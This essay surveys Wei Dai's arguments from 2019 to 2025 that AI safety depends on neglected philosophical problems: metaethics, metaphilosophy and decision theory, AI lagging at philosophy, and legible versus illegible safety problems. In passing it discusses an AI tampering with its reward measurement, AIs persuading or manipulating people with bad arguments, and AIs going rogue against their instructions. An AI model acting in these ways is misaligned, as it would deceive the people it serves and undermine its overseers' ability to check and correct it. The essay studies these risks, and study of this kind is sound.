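# Wei Dai on the neglect of philosophical problems in AI safety, 2019 to 2025

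## Two lists from 2019: sources of AI risk and problems for philosophers

Wei Dai is a computer engineer who first worked on cryptography and digital currency and has written for many years about the dangers of advanced AI. In a summary of his own record, Dai lists Crypto++ (1995), the first general-purpose open-source cryptography library, and b-money (1998), which predated Bitcoin and was one of the first descriptions of a currency that runs on a shared public ledger. He also proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent should choose in advance the best overall policy for everything it might observe, instead of picking the best act after each new observation.

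Dai argues that making AI safe depends on solving philosophical problems, that these may be too hard for human researchers, and that almost nobody is working on them. In AI safety, alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values its designers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of the value the future could hold. Metaethics is the study of what values and moral claims are, including whether there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks, while ordinary ethics is about what to do. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational, including choices that other agents can predict.

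### Twenty-six ways to fail

In March 2019 Dai spent a couple of hours listing every important source of AI risk he could think of, because there were by then too many to keep in mind. The result was Dai and Kokotajlo's *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (2019). Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who later worked at OpenAI, offered to maintain the list and became its co-author in January 2020. Dai wanted something like a checklist, so that if none of the things on it happen, then as far as anyone can tell, humanity has mostly eliminated AI as an existential risk. The original had 26 entries, and later additions brought it to 35. They include AI races, poor global coordination, AIs that learn the wrong goals, and coding errors such as a misplaced minus sign.

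Dai also wanted to stress again that AI risk is disjunctive, meaning it has many separate sources, any one of which could by itself cause disaster. He gives no figures, but made-up ones show why this matters. If there were ten independent sources, each with a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of escaping all ten would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, and removing one source completely would only lower it to about 37 percent. Someone who looks only at the problem they work on could feel much safer than they are.

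The sum depends heavily on the risks being independent, though. If the ten entries are ten names for one failure, the total risk is 5 percent and one solution deals with all of it. Dai admits that some entries are subcategories or causes of others, and that he often gave a risk its own number just to make it easier to notice. He suggested that somebody might eventually turn the list into a graph. So we can't infer much about the size of the danger from the number of entries. One commenter compared fixing each entry separately to overfitting, where a statistical model matches its data too closely to be useful elsewhere. The commenter preferred to look for simple measures that address several entries together, since those might also work on risks nobody has listed. That seems right if the entries share a cause, but it's far from obvious that the philosophical ones do. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*,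 Dai later drew the opposite conclusion, that at least one such risk will probably stay unsolved without a very long pause in AI development.

At least eight of the original 26 entries depend on a philosophical question. Number 8 is metaethical error, where designers build a system around a mistaken view of what values are. Number 10 covers other philosophical mistakes in the design, and Dai gives a wrong prior and a wrong decision theory as examples. A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis's probability after the evidence is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, so an AI that starts a true hypothesis at zero will keep it there however much evidence it sees. A wrong decision theory might lead an AI to refuse to cooperate with an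 exact copy of itself when both would gain, or to give in to threats that nobody would make against an agent that ignores threats.

Mind crime, number 17, is harm to minds inside an AI's own computations. To predict how people will react, an AI might simulate them in enough detail that the simulated people can suffer, and it might run and delete millions of them without anybody noticing.

Number 18 is premature value lock-in, which Dai describes as freezing one's current conception of what's good into a utility function (the score an AI tries to maximise). If a slave-trading empire had been able to do this in 1700, no later abolitionist could have changed its moral views. Number 14 is ethical disaster before moral maturity, in which people who are firmly in control of their AIs use them to do something terrible because they haven't yet worked out that it's terrible. They might create billions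 of digital workers and conclude a century later that those workers had been miserable. Dai has in mind suffering on such a scale that nothing done afterwards could make up for it.

In the last two cases the AI may be doing exactly what people want. Solving alignment in the narrow sense of obedience would leave both risks in place, and might make them worse by giving people more power to act on their mistakes. Michael Cohen, commenting under the list, thought the more usual worry about machines that pursue the wrong goal was still the fundamental one. He argued that even if we had an indestructible magic box that printed the true amount of good in the world on a screen, we wouldn't know how to build an agent that raises the number instead of tampering with the cameras pointed at the screen. Dai added this point to the list. It shows what disjunctive means, since the technical problem would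 remain even if the box settled all of ethics, and we would still need the box even if we could build an agent that reliably pursued any goal.

### Nine groups of questions

While following up on a question he had asked the philosopher William MacAskill in an online Q&A, Dai wondered whether philosophers were staying away from alignment because they didn't know what they could work on. So in August 2019 Dai wrote *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, which sorts the problems that had come up in his own thinking into nine groups.

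Dai lists decision theory first and asks how to resolve its standard debates. A famous one involves a closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. The million is already there or it isn't, so taking both boxes seems to cost nothing, yet the people who take only the closed box end up rich. This problem is a curiosity for humans, but it could be an ordinary situation for AIs, which may be able to read each other's source code.

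The group on infinite and astronomical ethics includes the question of whether we, or our AI, should care much more about a universe that can support a lot more computation. Under fair distribution, Dai asks whether everyone alive should get an equal share of the benefits of AI, or as much as they can afford to buy. A related group is called "metaphilosophical paternalism". However we divide the benefits, the recipients will use their own philosophical faculties to decide what to do with them. Dai asks whether that is likely to go well, or whether they will need some guidance in how to reason.

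The next group of problems is in metaphilosophy. Dai asks what makes philosophical reasoning correct and how anyone could specify this in the design of an AI. Another problem, philosophical forecasting, is to predict how a given AI technology will affect progress in philosophy relative to progress in everything else. Dai suspects that philosophy will fall behind. On preference aggregation, he asks how two AIs that want to merge should combine their preferences. One reader found this question odd, since the AIs would surely do it however they liked. Dai answered that he mostly meant how people should program them to do it, but that a cautious AI might also stop and ask its user, who would then need an answer.

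The last two groups are normativity and metaethical policing. Normativity concerns what it is for something to be a reason, or for someone to be under an "ought", and whether an AI needs to understand this. Metaethical policing means finding the metaethical assumptions hidden in other people's alignment proposals. Dai thought alignment researchers had become good at not trusting their own moral theories too much, but were less careful with their metaethical ideas.

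### When the theory of value is wrong

Dai worked through a case of this kind in the comments under Dai's own *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025). Dai argues that if moral realism is true, meaning that there are objective moral truths, then aligning an AI to human values is pointless, and the AI should find out the moral truth and follow that instead. But if a company builds this truth-seeking AI and realism is false, there is no moral truth for it to find. A very powerful machine would then act on whatever its search happened to return, with no human values to restrain it, an outcome Dai calls disastrous.

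His third case is probably the most important in practice. Moral noncognitivism is the view that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe anything. Dai takes this to mean that people can't be wrong about their values, so it doesn't matter how they should think about them. A designer who believes this will build an AI that takes people's values as it finds them. If people can in fact be wrong, the AI will act on their moral errors when they needed help noticing them. Dai adds that researchers can build in noncognitivism without believing it or meaning to, by never asking how an AI should help people think about their values.

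The first case is slightly overstated. A realist may well think that people's considered values are the best available evidence of moral truth, in which case an AI that follows them would still be useful, though less reliable than one would like. Some noncognitivists would also deny that their view makes moral error impossible. But the argument still holds, because it requires only that different theories favour different designs and that picking the wrong design could be very harmful.

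The title of the post adapts a rule from cryptography, "don't roll your own crypto". As an intern at a large software company, Dai got the job of breaking a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output an outsider shouldn't be able to predict. Someone in another department had invented it for a product, against the standard advice to choose an established algorithm. Dai had no experience of this kind of code-breaking, but he quickly found a clean attack, and the inventor gave up. Cryptographers have so many experiences like this that they learn to distrust their own confidence. Philosophers rarely get the chance, because clean attacks hardly exist in philosophy. A critic can usually only show that a view has some ugly implication, and a determined believer will accept the implication. Dai advised people not to stake anything highly consequential on a metaethical theory they had invented,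 though he didn't tell them to stop inventing such theories.

Several commenters doubted the analogy. A programmer who obeys the rule can use a library that experts have tried and failed for years to break, but no metaethical theory has been tested like that. Dai replied that the analogy is about how easily people become overconfident. He said they hold firm positions that contradict other people's firm positions, although nobody has explored more than a small fraction of the possible arguments. This defends his diagnosis, but the advice is still hard to follow, because an AI developer has to assume something. Dai prefers to design safety schemes that don't depend on which metaethical position is right, and to explain for each plausible position why the scheme would still turn out acceptably. If that proves too hard, he wants researchers to say so plainly to company leaders, officials and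 the public, and to support a pause. Another commenter proposed avoiding philosophy altogether and relying on the evolutionary science of morality, but identified this approach as naturalism, which is itself a metaethical theory, so the proposal seems to support Dai's point.

### Objections to the list

The August list drew two serious objections. One researcher agreed that philosophers could contribute a lot to AI safety, but had a list of topics almost entirely different from Dai's. The first topic was agency. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had asked when it is useful to predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, and the researcher wanted philosophers to work out the details, which were still very vague. The next topic was a rigorous statement of the arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, with every assumption marked. The last was an examination of safety schemes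 that depend on breaking hard thinking into small pieces that humans can check.

Dai accepted the last item and pointed out that the second included several of his own, since slow philosophical progress is one of his reasons for thinking AI dangerous. The researcher conceded this, but they still disagreed about agency. Dai thought that economists' definition of a rational agent, as something that maximises a utility function, was appealing in theory and useful in practice, while the researcher thought it didn't help much. The researcher endorsed work on all of Dai's items but ranked others much higher. The exchange suggests that people who agree philosophy is neglected may disagree about which philosophical problems should take priority, which would make recruiting harder.

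The other, more fundamental objection came from a commenter who sorted Dai's questions by whether work on them could make progress, and put metaphilosophy and normativity among those that philosophers have in effect finished with. The commenter argued that life has no inherent purpose and that no argument could ever show one ethical theory to be the correct one, so people sent to work on these questions would be "sad miners" in an exhausted mine. The commenter was more hopeful about decision theory, where a general solution might never come but work on parts of the subject would be worthwhile.

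The commenter may be right about ethics, but this is a confident metaethical claim, and a company that built an AI on it would be doing what Dai later warned against. Even an unanswerable question can require a decision. The programmer of the merging AIs has to choose how to combine their preferences, and a proof that no method is uniquely correct wouldn't help with that choice.

### Engineers without physicists

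Looking back in autumn 2025, Dai said a few philosophers had told him over the years that they found the list helpful or would think about working on some of it, but he knew of no concrete follow-up. AI companies were by then worth trillions of dollars together, yet the only professional philosopher he knew of who worked on alignment was Amanda Askell, at the AI company Anthropic. He compared this to building a fusion reactor with engineers and no physicists. He thought the situation in AI was worse in one respect, because physics is settled enough for engineers to learn and apply, while alignment researchers have no settled ethics or metaethics to learn.

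Dai traced part of the neglect to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Modern alignment research grew out of Yudkowsky's work, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts, and Dai thinks the field inherited some harmful attitudes from him. One was that the main plan should be a race to build a friendly AI before someone builds an unfriendly one. Another was that metaethics was already solved and decision theory was the most important open problem. The third was that academic philosophers are bad at their jobs and the problems aren't so hard, so alignment researchers can solve them along the way. Dai admits that he may not have argued hard enough against these attitudes because he benefited from them, since his own interest was decision theory.

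Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, disagreed strongly. She thought academic philosophers weren't especially bad at their jobs but had historically lacked the right tools, which theoretical computer science now provides. In her view, a mathematical theory of agents would address values and decisions together, since neither makes much sense without the other. She also warned against being so sceptical that half-formed ideas can never be developed. A third participant replied that this reframing removes whatever made people care about the problem and leaves a formal exercise. Decision theory is the obvious test, because formal methods have gone furthest there, and the results are mixed. The field gained new theories, including UDT, but in 2023 Dai published a post titled "UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever".

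Two philosophers explained why their profession had stayed away from these problems. The first, who had moved into AI safety full-time, had seriously considered working on questions like Dai's but decided against it. This philosopher thought each question would take a great deal of reading and probably a book, and that other philosophers would remain unconvinced because their most basic intuitions differ. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle ethics and metaethics, and persuaded very few of his colleagues. In population ethics, which concerns how many people there should be and how well off, there are proofs that every possible answer has some unpleasant consequence. The second philosopher blamed weak demand, since people in AI showed little sign of wanting such work or planning to use it. Dai replied that he had meant the list to be comprehensive and hadn't ranked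 it, and that in 2019 he still hoped for a call to arms that would bring in a large share of the profession. He counts the difficulty of the problems as a reason to slow AI down.

Dai's picture of staffing was too bleak even then (the first philosopher knew of at least a few colleagues working on alignment at Anthropic), and it is now out of date. By July 2026, Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) had named five philosophers at Anthropic (Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein, Jackson Kernion and Harvey Lederman, who was about to start) and five at Google DeepMind. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* adds a sixth at Google DeepMind, Henry Shevlin. The real totals are probably higher. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them", according to the University of York's *Tech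 boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

By contrast, OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left within a year of joining (The Irish Times, *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, 2026). *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (波波夫, 2026), an essay from the research institute of the Chinese technology company Tencent, reports that she was OpenAI's only full-time ethicist and that the company doesn't plan to have a single chief ethics officer again.

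It's less clear that the new hires are working on Dai's problems. Lederman's job is "alignment and character", and Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes his as helping to design the character and constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That work bears more directly on ethics than on metaphilosophy. Dai wanted philosophers for their questioning, but Akyol (2026), in *Thinkers Into Hinkers?*, worries that institutional pressure leads them to apply a company's framework and stop questioning it.

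The closest match to his list may now be the agenda of a university research group. Weinberg (2026) reports in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* that the London School of Economics has received $5.3 million for a group that will study the largest challenges from transformative AI, along with foundational questions about value and rational choice. If the group succeeds, alignment researchers might one day have results to learn and apply, as engineers do with physics, though hiring philosophers isn't enough to produce them.

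## The 2024 argument that AI may lag at philosophy

Dai's August 2019 list included the question of whether AI would speed up philosophy as much as everything else, and he suspected that it wouldn't. He explained why in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024). Dai had been playing with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. It produced impressive landscapes but gave people four or six fingers, or two thumbs on one hand. Dai feared that later AIs would have a similar gap in philosophical competence, meaning the ability to reach correct or well-justified answers to philosophical questions. They might excel at science and engineering but reason badly about what to do with the results.

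### Hands and philosophy

Dai collected several explanations for why AI draws hands badly. A hand can take many poses and grip many objects, and a picture shows only part of it. In most training pictures, the hands are small and blurry. They also make up so little of the training data that the AI gains little from devoting much of its capacity to them. People had been working on the problem since at least 2022, with limited success. One fix was to send the finished picture to a second program that redrew the hands, though the new hands didn't necessarily fit the objects they were holding. Another was to add "hands" to the list of things the picture should leave out, which produced fewer hands and made the remaining ones look better.

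Even so, Dai didn't think hands were a very hard problem. Their anatomy is well understood. Anyone can see when a hand has six fingers, so developers find out quickly whether a fix has worked. They can build what they know about hands into the fix, and if they need more good examples, they can photograph some.

Philosophy has many of the features that made hands hard for AI at first, and none of those that eventually made them easy. Good philosophical writing is scarce, much of what is called philosophy doesn't help, and all of it together is a small share of AI training text. Nobody can collect more correct philosophy the way they can take more photographs of hands. We also have no good explicit account of how correct philosophical reasoning works, and we can't easily tell whether an AI is getting better at it. Dai added that more people were visibly working on AI's hands than on its philosophy.

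One commenter asked whether good examples of philosophy exist but are hard to pick out, or whether nobody can tell which ones are good. Dai gave some weight to both possibilities. The difference matters because in the first case a company could pay experts to pick out the good examples.

Another commenter doubted that the AI was worse at hands than at landscapes. People are very sensitive to anything odd about a hand, the commenter argued, so the landscapes might be just as wrong without anybody noticing. Dai answered that a human artist who could paint landscapes that good would certainly get the number of fingers right, so the AI's abilities were lopsided compared with ours. If the commenter was right, though, the outlook for philosophy is worse, because AIs would be making mistakes everywhere and we would catch only the kinds we are good at noticing, which for most people don't include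 bad arguments in metaethics.

AI did get better at drawing hands, as Dai had expected. In a later comment he wrote that it now drew them much better, but that the leading models of early 2025 still couldn't count fingers. When he showed them a picture with eight, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all counted ten, and ChatGPT 4o counted twelve. Those models are long out of date, so we can't learn much about today's AI from the miscount. The improvement in drawing supports only the easy half of the analogy, that developers can fix a problem when they can see it. It doesn't show what happens when they can't.

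### What is correct philosophical reasoning?

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai had already tried to work out what philosophers do when they reason well. He describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions they have no established method for answering. It seems to work on almost anything, but very slowly. People have used it on some problems for thousands of years without reaching a final answer.

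Dai contrasts this with mathematics, where a proof can end an argument. He compares mathematics to NP, a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are quick to check. Finding the factors of a huge number may take years, for example, but anyone can check them by multiplying. In philosophy, each argument meets a counterargument, which meets another, and there may be no fixed number of rounds that settles the question. Dai likens this to a machine, imagined by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can revise its answer any number of times. The machine has solved a problem if it eventually settles on the correct answer, but somebody watching it never knows whether the current answer is the last one.

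He then divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and gradually changing how one does both in response to reading and debate. Dai thinks there is some chance that it would work to train an AI only to evaluate, and then have a computer search for the arguments that score highest, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that it's safe to leave out the other two activities. An AI would have too few examples to learn how people come up with new ideas. The gradual change in a philosopher's judgement is even harder to learn because others can't observe it directly. Someone who loses an argument about personal identity may trust a whole class of similar arguments less afterwards, and very little of this will appear in their next paper.

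The point about new ideas looks weaker than it did in 2019, since AIs now produce many new ideas in mathematics. But in mathematics a checker can reject the bad ones.

*Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) is partly an intellectual autobiography. Dai moved from science to the philosophy of science, then to probability theory and decision theory, and at about 35 to metaphilosophy, each time by asking where the previous answer came from. Ten years later he was making little progress, and almost no one else was working on the subject. He describes the positions of four people he knew, whom he does not name. One expected the first advanced AI to make it possible to copy human minds into computers quickly, and the copies could then do the philosophy. Another had an unpublished idea that was pretty sure to work, but was too busy to discuss it. A third kept the subject in the back of their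 mind, and the fourth thought it important and neglected but was better suited to other work.

A commenter who was building a company replied that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, and that people who reason abstractly for long without contact with reality usually go wrong. The commenter expected to learn more philosophy by building institutions than by thinking alone. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever cleared up that way. The commenter mentioned becoming less confused about practical decisions and about their own values, which is some progress, but on questions far from decision theory or metaethics.

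Dai agreed that there might be no correct method and wished more people would study the possibility. Another reader pointed out that even if there were none, people would need to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before delegating anything. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* proposes precise definitions of philosophy and wisdom. Its diagnosis is similar to Dai's: the lack of such definitions is the main obstacle to automating either.

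### What could go wrong

Under the post about hands, a sceptical commenter asked Dai what specific problems he expected if nobody solved philosophical competence in time. The first of the three he named was that "the super-alignment effort will fail", meaning the plan to have AIs do much of the work of aligning more powerful AIs. Dai didn't explain why, but his other writing suggests that if parts of that work are philosophical, AIs that are bad at philosophy will get those parts wrong, and the researchers may not be able to tell.

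The second harm was that technology would keep advancing faster than the wisdom to handle it. Dai thought this was already happening with AI, citing people who want to build it as fast as possible because they think it will automatically share their values. If value lock-in becomes possible, many people might lock in their present religious or ideological values to show loyalty. The third harm was that developers would optimise AIs for persuasion, and people wouldn't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments. This could happen even if AIs were good at philosophy, since an AI that knows the right answer can still argue for a wrong one.

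The commenter had several reasons to doubt that philosophy needed special attention. AIs might learn it from the existing literature and from human feedback, where people rate an AI's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more common. Dai said only that he was uncertain about this, and that the uncertainty left a lot of room for risk. His analogy also supplies an answer that he didn't give. Feedback fixes hands because raters can see the fingers, but raters who can't recognise good philosophy will reward whatever sounds like it.

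The commenter also thought that people would notice if AIs were incompetent and wouldn't hand them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai has argued elsewhere that the danger comes later, when AIs seem to improve. In early 2024 hardly anyone trusted AIs with philosophy. If AIs came to sound much better at it without improving much, many people would trust them and be hard to dissuade. The comparison with mathematicians seems to favour Dai, because we catch bad mathematicians by checking their proofs.

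A commenter also questioned whether philosophy is more than one case of a general problem, that AIs may learn to produce work that looks good to us but isn't. An AI could propose an economic policy with the same defect, so the commenter preferred to work on evaluation in general. Dai replied that we can probably recover from a bad economic policy. This shows that philosophical mistakes may matter more, but not that they need their own research programme. A better reply is that a government can try a policy and look at the results, and general evaluation methods that rely on such results won't carry over to a theory of ethics.

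### After a year of proofs

Progress in mathematics in 2026 fits Dai's argument fairly well. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

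AI could lag at philosophy and still be fairly good at it. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), places current models below doctoral students and above most undergraduates. This is one blogger's impression, but if it's roughly right, AIs have learned a good deal of philosophy from existing texts and feedback, as Dai's sceptical commenter expected. Dai can accept this, since he is arguing about a gap between fields, which can widen even as AI improves in all of them. But if we can't reliably measure philosophical competence, we can't reliably measure how far it lags either, and it's hard to say what evidence would show that he was wrong.

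Dai has also suggested the opposite, that philosophy may advance faster than science and technology once AIs can think very fast, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. Bentham's Bulldog gives the same reason for optimism.

However, fast thinking helps only if somebody can tell which thoughts are good. Dai describes philosophy as an exponentially growing tree of arguments and counterarguments. If every argument had five serious replies, ten rounds would produce nearly ten million lines of argument. AIs could write them all out, but no human could read them, and philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. Dai also worries that AIs will slow philosophy down in absolute terms, because they will be better at convincing people of plausible ideas than at finding true ones.

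### Teaching AIs to reason as we would

In January 2026 Carlsmith published *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, writing for himself rather than for Anthropic. He agrees with Dai that the subject matters but is more hopeful about it. He thinks much of philosophy consists of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, suppose we define knowledge as a true belief held for good reason. Someone who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time has such a belief but doesn't seem to know the time, so the definition needs work. AIs will constantly face this sort of problem because they will have to decide what counts as honesty or manipulation in situations their training never covered.

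Carlsmith says "human-like" because some of these questions may have no objectively correct answer. If so, we want AIs to extend our concepts as we would on reflection, even if another species would do it differently. He separates the capability to reason like this from the disposition to do it. He expects the capability to arrive by default, because a superintelligent AI would be better than us at everything, including human-like philosophy. He thinks getting the AI to use that capability is harder.

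Carlsmith also thinks people exaggerate how much philosophy we need to settle in advance. We don't need subtle ethics to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives, and an AI that is unsure about a hard case can often just ask. So we could first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use them to help with the finer questions. He makes an exception for manipulation, because even the AIs that help with early research will be able to manipulate us, and we may not understand the new cases well enough to distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

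For the work itself, he suggests training on the best human examples, having excellent philosophers evaluate the results, and using AIs to help people judge reasoning they couldn't judge alone. He concedes that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other abstract work. Researchers can grade old forecasts against what happened, but in ethics they can only look at settled opinion, which may be wrong.

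Dai replied that Carlsmith had underplayed the difficulties. He argued that human feedback is slow and expensive, and unsafe to rely on once a superhuman AI is optimising for the raters' approval. He found the public results on AI-assisted oversight underwhelming so far. An AI might also look competent while missing important parts of human philosophy. Philosophers disagree so much, even within a single tradition, that much of what they believe must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone else, have AIs reproduce the whole range of human philosophies, or find some compromise, and Dai found none of these options acceptable.

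Dai and Carlsmith could both be right about capability, because Carlsmith's argument is about an AI that has already surpassed us at everything. Dai is worried about an earlier period, when AIs outdo people in most fields but lag or go wrong in philosophy, and when he thinks it may be too late to stop. (He later saw a narrow way out, if the AIs realised they were bad at philosophy and understood what this meant for strategy.) Carlsmith grants that the timing could matter, and his default is least reassuring in this earlier period. An AI's ability to ask us also helps less if, as Dai says, our own philosophy is in such poor shape.

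### Is philosophy just another science?

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (April 2026) sets out a more direct challenge. Williamson, a former professor of logic, holds that philosophy is a science that differs from the others no more than they differ from each other. Its methods overlap heavily with theirs, and it advances through small contributions from thousands of people. If he is right, AIs that can automate physics and mathematics should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at once. The post's author had leaned towards Williamson six months earlier, but by the time of the post thought Dai was more likely to be right.

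Dai asked in reply why, if philosophy is just another science, we understand it so much less well. Logic and set theory give us a formal account of mathematics. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer could run and gives the simpler ones more weight at the start. Both are far from perfect, but we have nothing remotely like them for philosophy.

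This is a good question for Williamson, but the answer may not tell us much about AI. Solomonoff induction can't be computed, and engineers have built AIs that write good prose without any formal theory of good prose. Feedback probably matters more. One commenter observed that AIs that decided two plus two was five wouldn't accomplish much, whereas nothing except humans would stop AIs that adopted a terrible moral view. That would be true even if Williamson were right about how philosophers work.

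### Could AIs find the answers for us?

Dai discussed these problems with Fin Moorhouse in an interview that Forethought, a research organisation, released in June 2026. They asked whether the wisdom of the most advanced AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science, and whether we have to solve metaphilosophy before trusting AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. They also asked whether a good future requires people to agree about philosophy, or only well-designed institutions. Good institutions could stop one group's mistakes from binding everybody, but deciding which institutions are good is partly a philosophical question.

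Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, wrote *Can AI do philosophy?* as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He gives about 60 percent odds that we could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, but doesn't predict when. He also argues that even if AIs fall short, they will probably get closer to the right answers than humans. Dai's low opinion of human philosophy arguably supports this second claim, because it implies a lower standard for AIs to beat.

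One argument for optimism is that evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, yet we ended up knowing some philosophy, so AIs that we deliberately train to think clearly should do better. The weak point is how much philosophy we really know. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know the answer to a probability puzzle called the Sleeping Beauty problem, while admitting that others will disagree. An AI trained by people who favor a different answer would presumably sound just as sure.

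Bentham's Bulldog also describes two plans. In the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning until the AIs are somewhat better than the humans. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. That's often true, since many people who could never write like Parfit can see that he is good, but it isn't always. To be sure that a chess move is the best one, for example, you have to consider all the replies to it, which is about as hard as finding the move. If an early grader favours an attractive mistake, later generations may inherit it. In a separate Forethought interview with Adelstein, Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

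Carl Shulman proposed the other plan, in which developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different rules of reasoning, for example about how far to trust intuitions or how much to value simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in fields like mathematics and forecasting, and then put the philosophical questions to the best performer. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, but accepts that success in the checkable fields might not carry over to philosophy. If two AIs forecast elections equally well but disagree about whether animal suffering matters, their forecasting records wouldn't show which one to ask about factory farming.

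As a further safeguard, Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting AIs on questions where very different methods lead to the same answer. A commenter had made a similar suggestion to Dai in 2019, that people keep building better models of philosophy and gain confidence if the models continue to agree. Dai thought this could work but was much riskier than properly understanding philosophy. The models might all fail on whole classes of philosophical problems, and nobody would know to test for the ones people hadn't yet discovered.

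## The 2025 argument about legible and illegible safety problems

Problems that nobody knows to test for are also dangerous when somebody has to decide whether an AI is ready for release. On 4 November 2025 Dai published *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, which sorts safety problems by whether the people making that decision can see them. A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers understand, so they are unlikely to deploy an AI while it looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well deploy an AI without a solution. Dai knows that legibility comes in degrees, but treats it as all or nothing to keep things simple. His argument goes roughly like this:

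1. Leaders hold back an AI while a problem they understand looks unsolved.
2. They don't hold it back for problems they don't understand.
3. So when researchers solve a legible problem, leaders deploy sooner.
4. Sooner deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.
5. So, as far as existential risk is concerned, work on highly legible problems does little good and may do harm.

Dai compares work on legible problems to making AI more capable, because both bring deployment closer. Work on illegible problems doesn't have that drawback. He would still rather make these problems legible than attack them directly, because a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem its leaders don't know they have. He thinks making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it, since leaders who understand a problem will wait for a solution. He adds that researchers and funders probably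 have the same blind spots as leaders, which would explain why so few people work on illegible problems.

### A philosopher goes to Anthropic

Dai thought of the argument as he woke up the day after Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for Anthropic. Dai had said for years that he wanted more philosophers to work on alignment, but the news made him feel "inexplicably bad". He decided that he had really wanted philosophers to work on the illegible problems, at first by making them legible.

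Carlsmith had his own doubts about working on Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Most of the danger might come from AIs that disobey such a document, and improving the text wouldn't help much with that. He still thought the work was worth trying, partly because an AI could also cause a catastrophe by faithfully following bad instructions. He considered the charge that Anthropic makes the AI race worse and concluded that the company probably does more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would like to be. Dai's objection is different because it would apply even to a company with good motives. If safety work makes an AI look ready, leaders may release it while problems they can't see remain.

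One commenter thought this was wrong about Carlsmith. The commenter argued that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor constitution, so without Carlsmith, dangerously capable AI would arrive just as fast, with a worse constitution. That seems right, unless Anthropic's leaders would wait to fix a bad constitution. Another commenter pointed out that a philosopher at Anthropic could make illegible problems legible to the people who work there. Dai agreed and hoped that Carlsmith would spend more of his time on this.

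The post also grew partly out of Dai's exchange with the philosopher who had blamed the profession's absence from AI safety on weak demand. Dai told this philosopher that he wanted philosophers to start by explaining the hard problems on his 2019 list to researchers, decision-makers and the public, not necessarily to solve them, especially as so few philosophers were available. This much more modest request partly answers the complaint that each problem would take a book and still leave other philosophers unconvinced, because a philosopher can show that a question is open and dangerous without persuading anyone of an answer.

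### Do leaders wait?

The argument depends on whether leaders really hold back deployment until researchers solve the legible problems. To illustrate with made-up figures (not Dai's), suppose a good outcome requires solving one legible problem and one illegible problem, and the chance that researchers have solved the illegible one by year t is t/20. If leaders deploy as soon as somebody solves the legible problem, and that would normally happen in year 10, the chance of success is 10/20, or 50 percent. Extra work that brings the legible solution forward to year 8 lowers this to 40 percent.

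Now suppose leaders will deploy in year 10 whether or not the problems are solved. The illegible problem still has a 50 percent chance of being solved by then, and we can assume the legible one has a 60 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance of solving both is 30 percent. Extra work that raises the legible problem's chance to 80 percent raises the chance of solving both to 40 percent. So the same work does harm if leaders wait but helps if they don't. With these figures, it does harm on average if leaders are more likely than not to wait.

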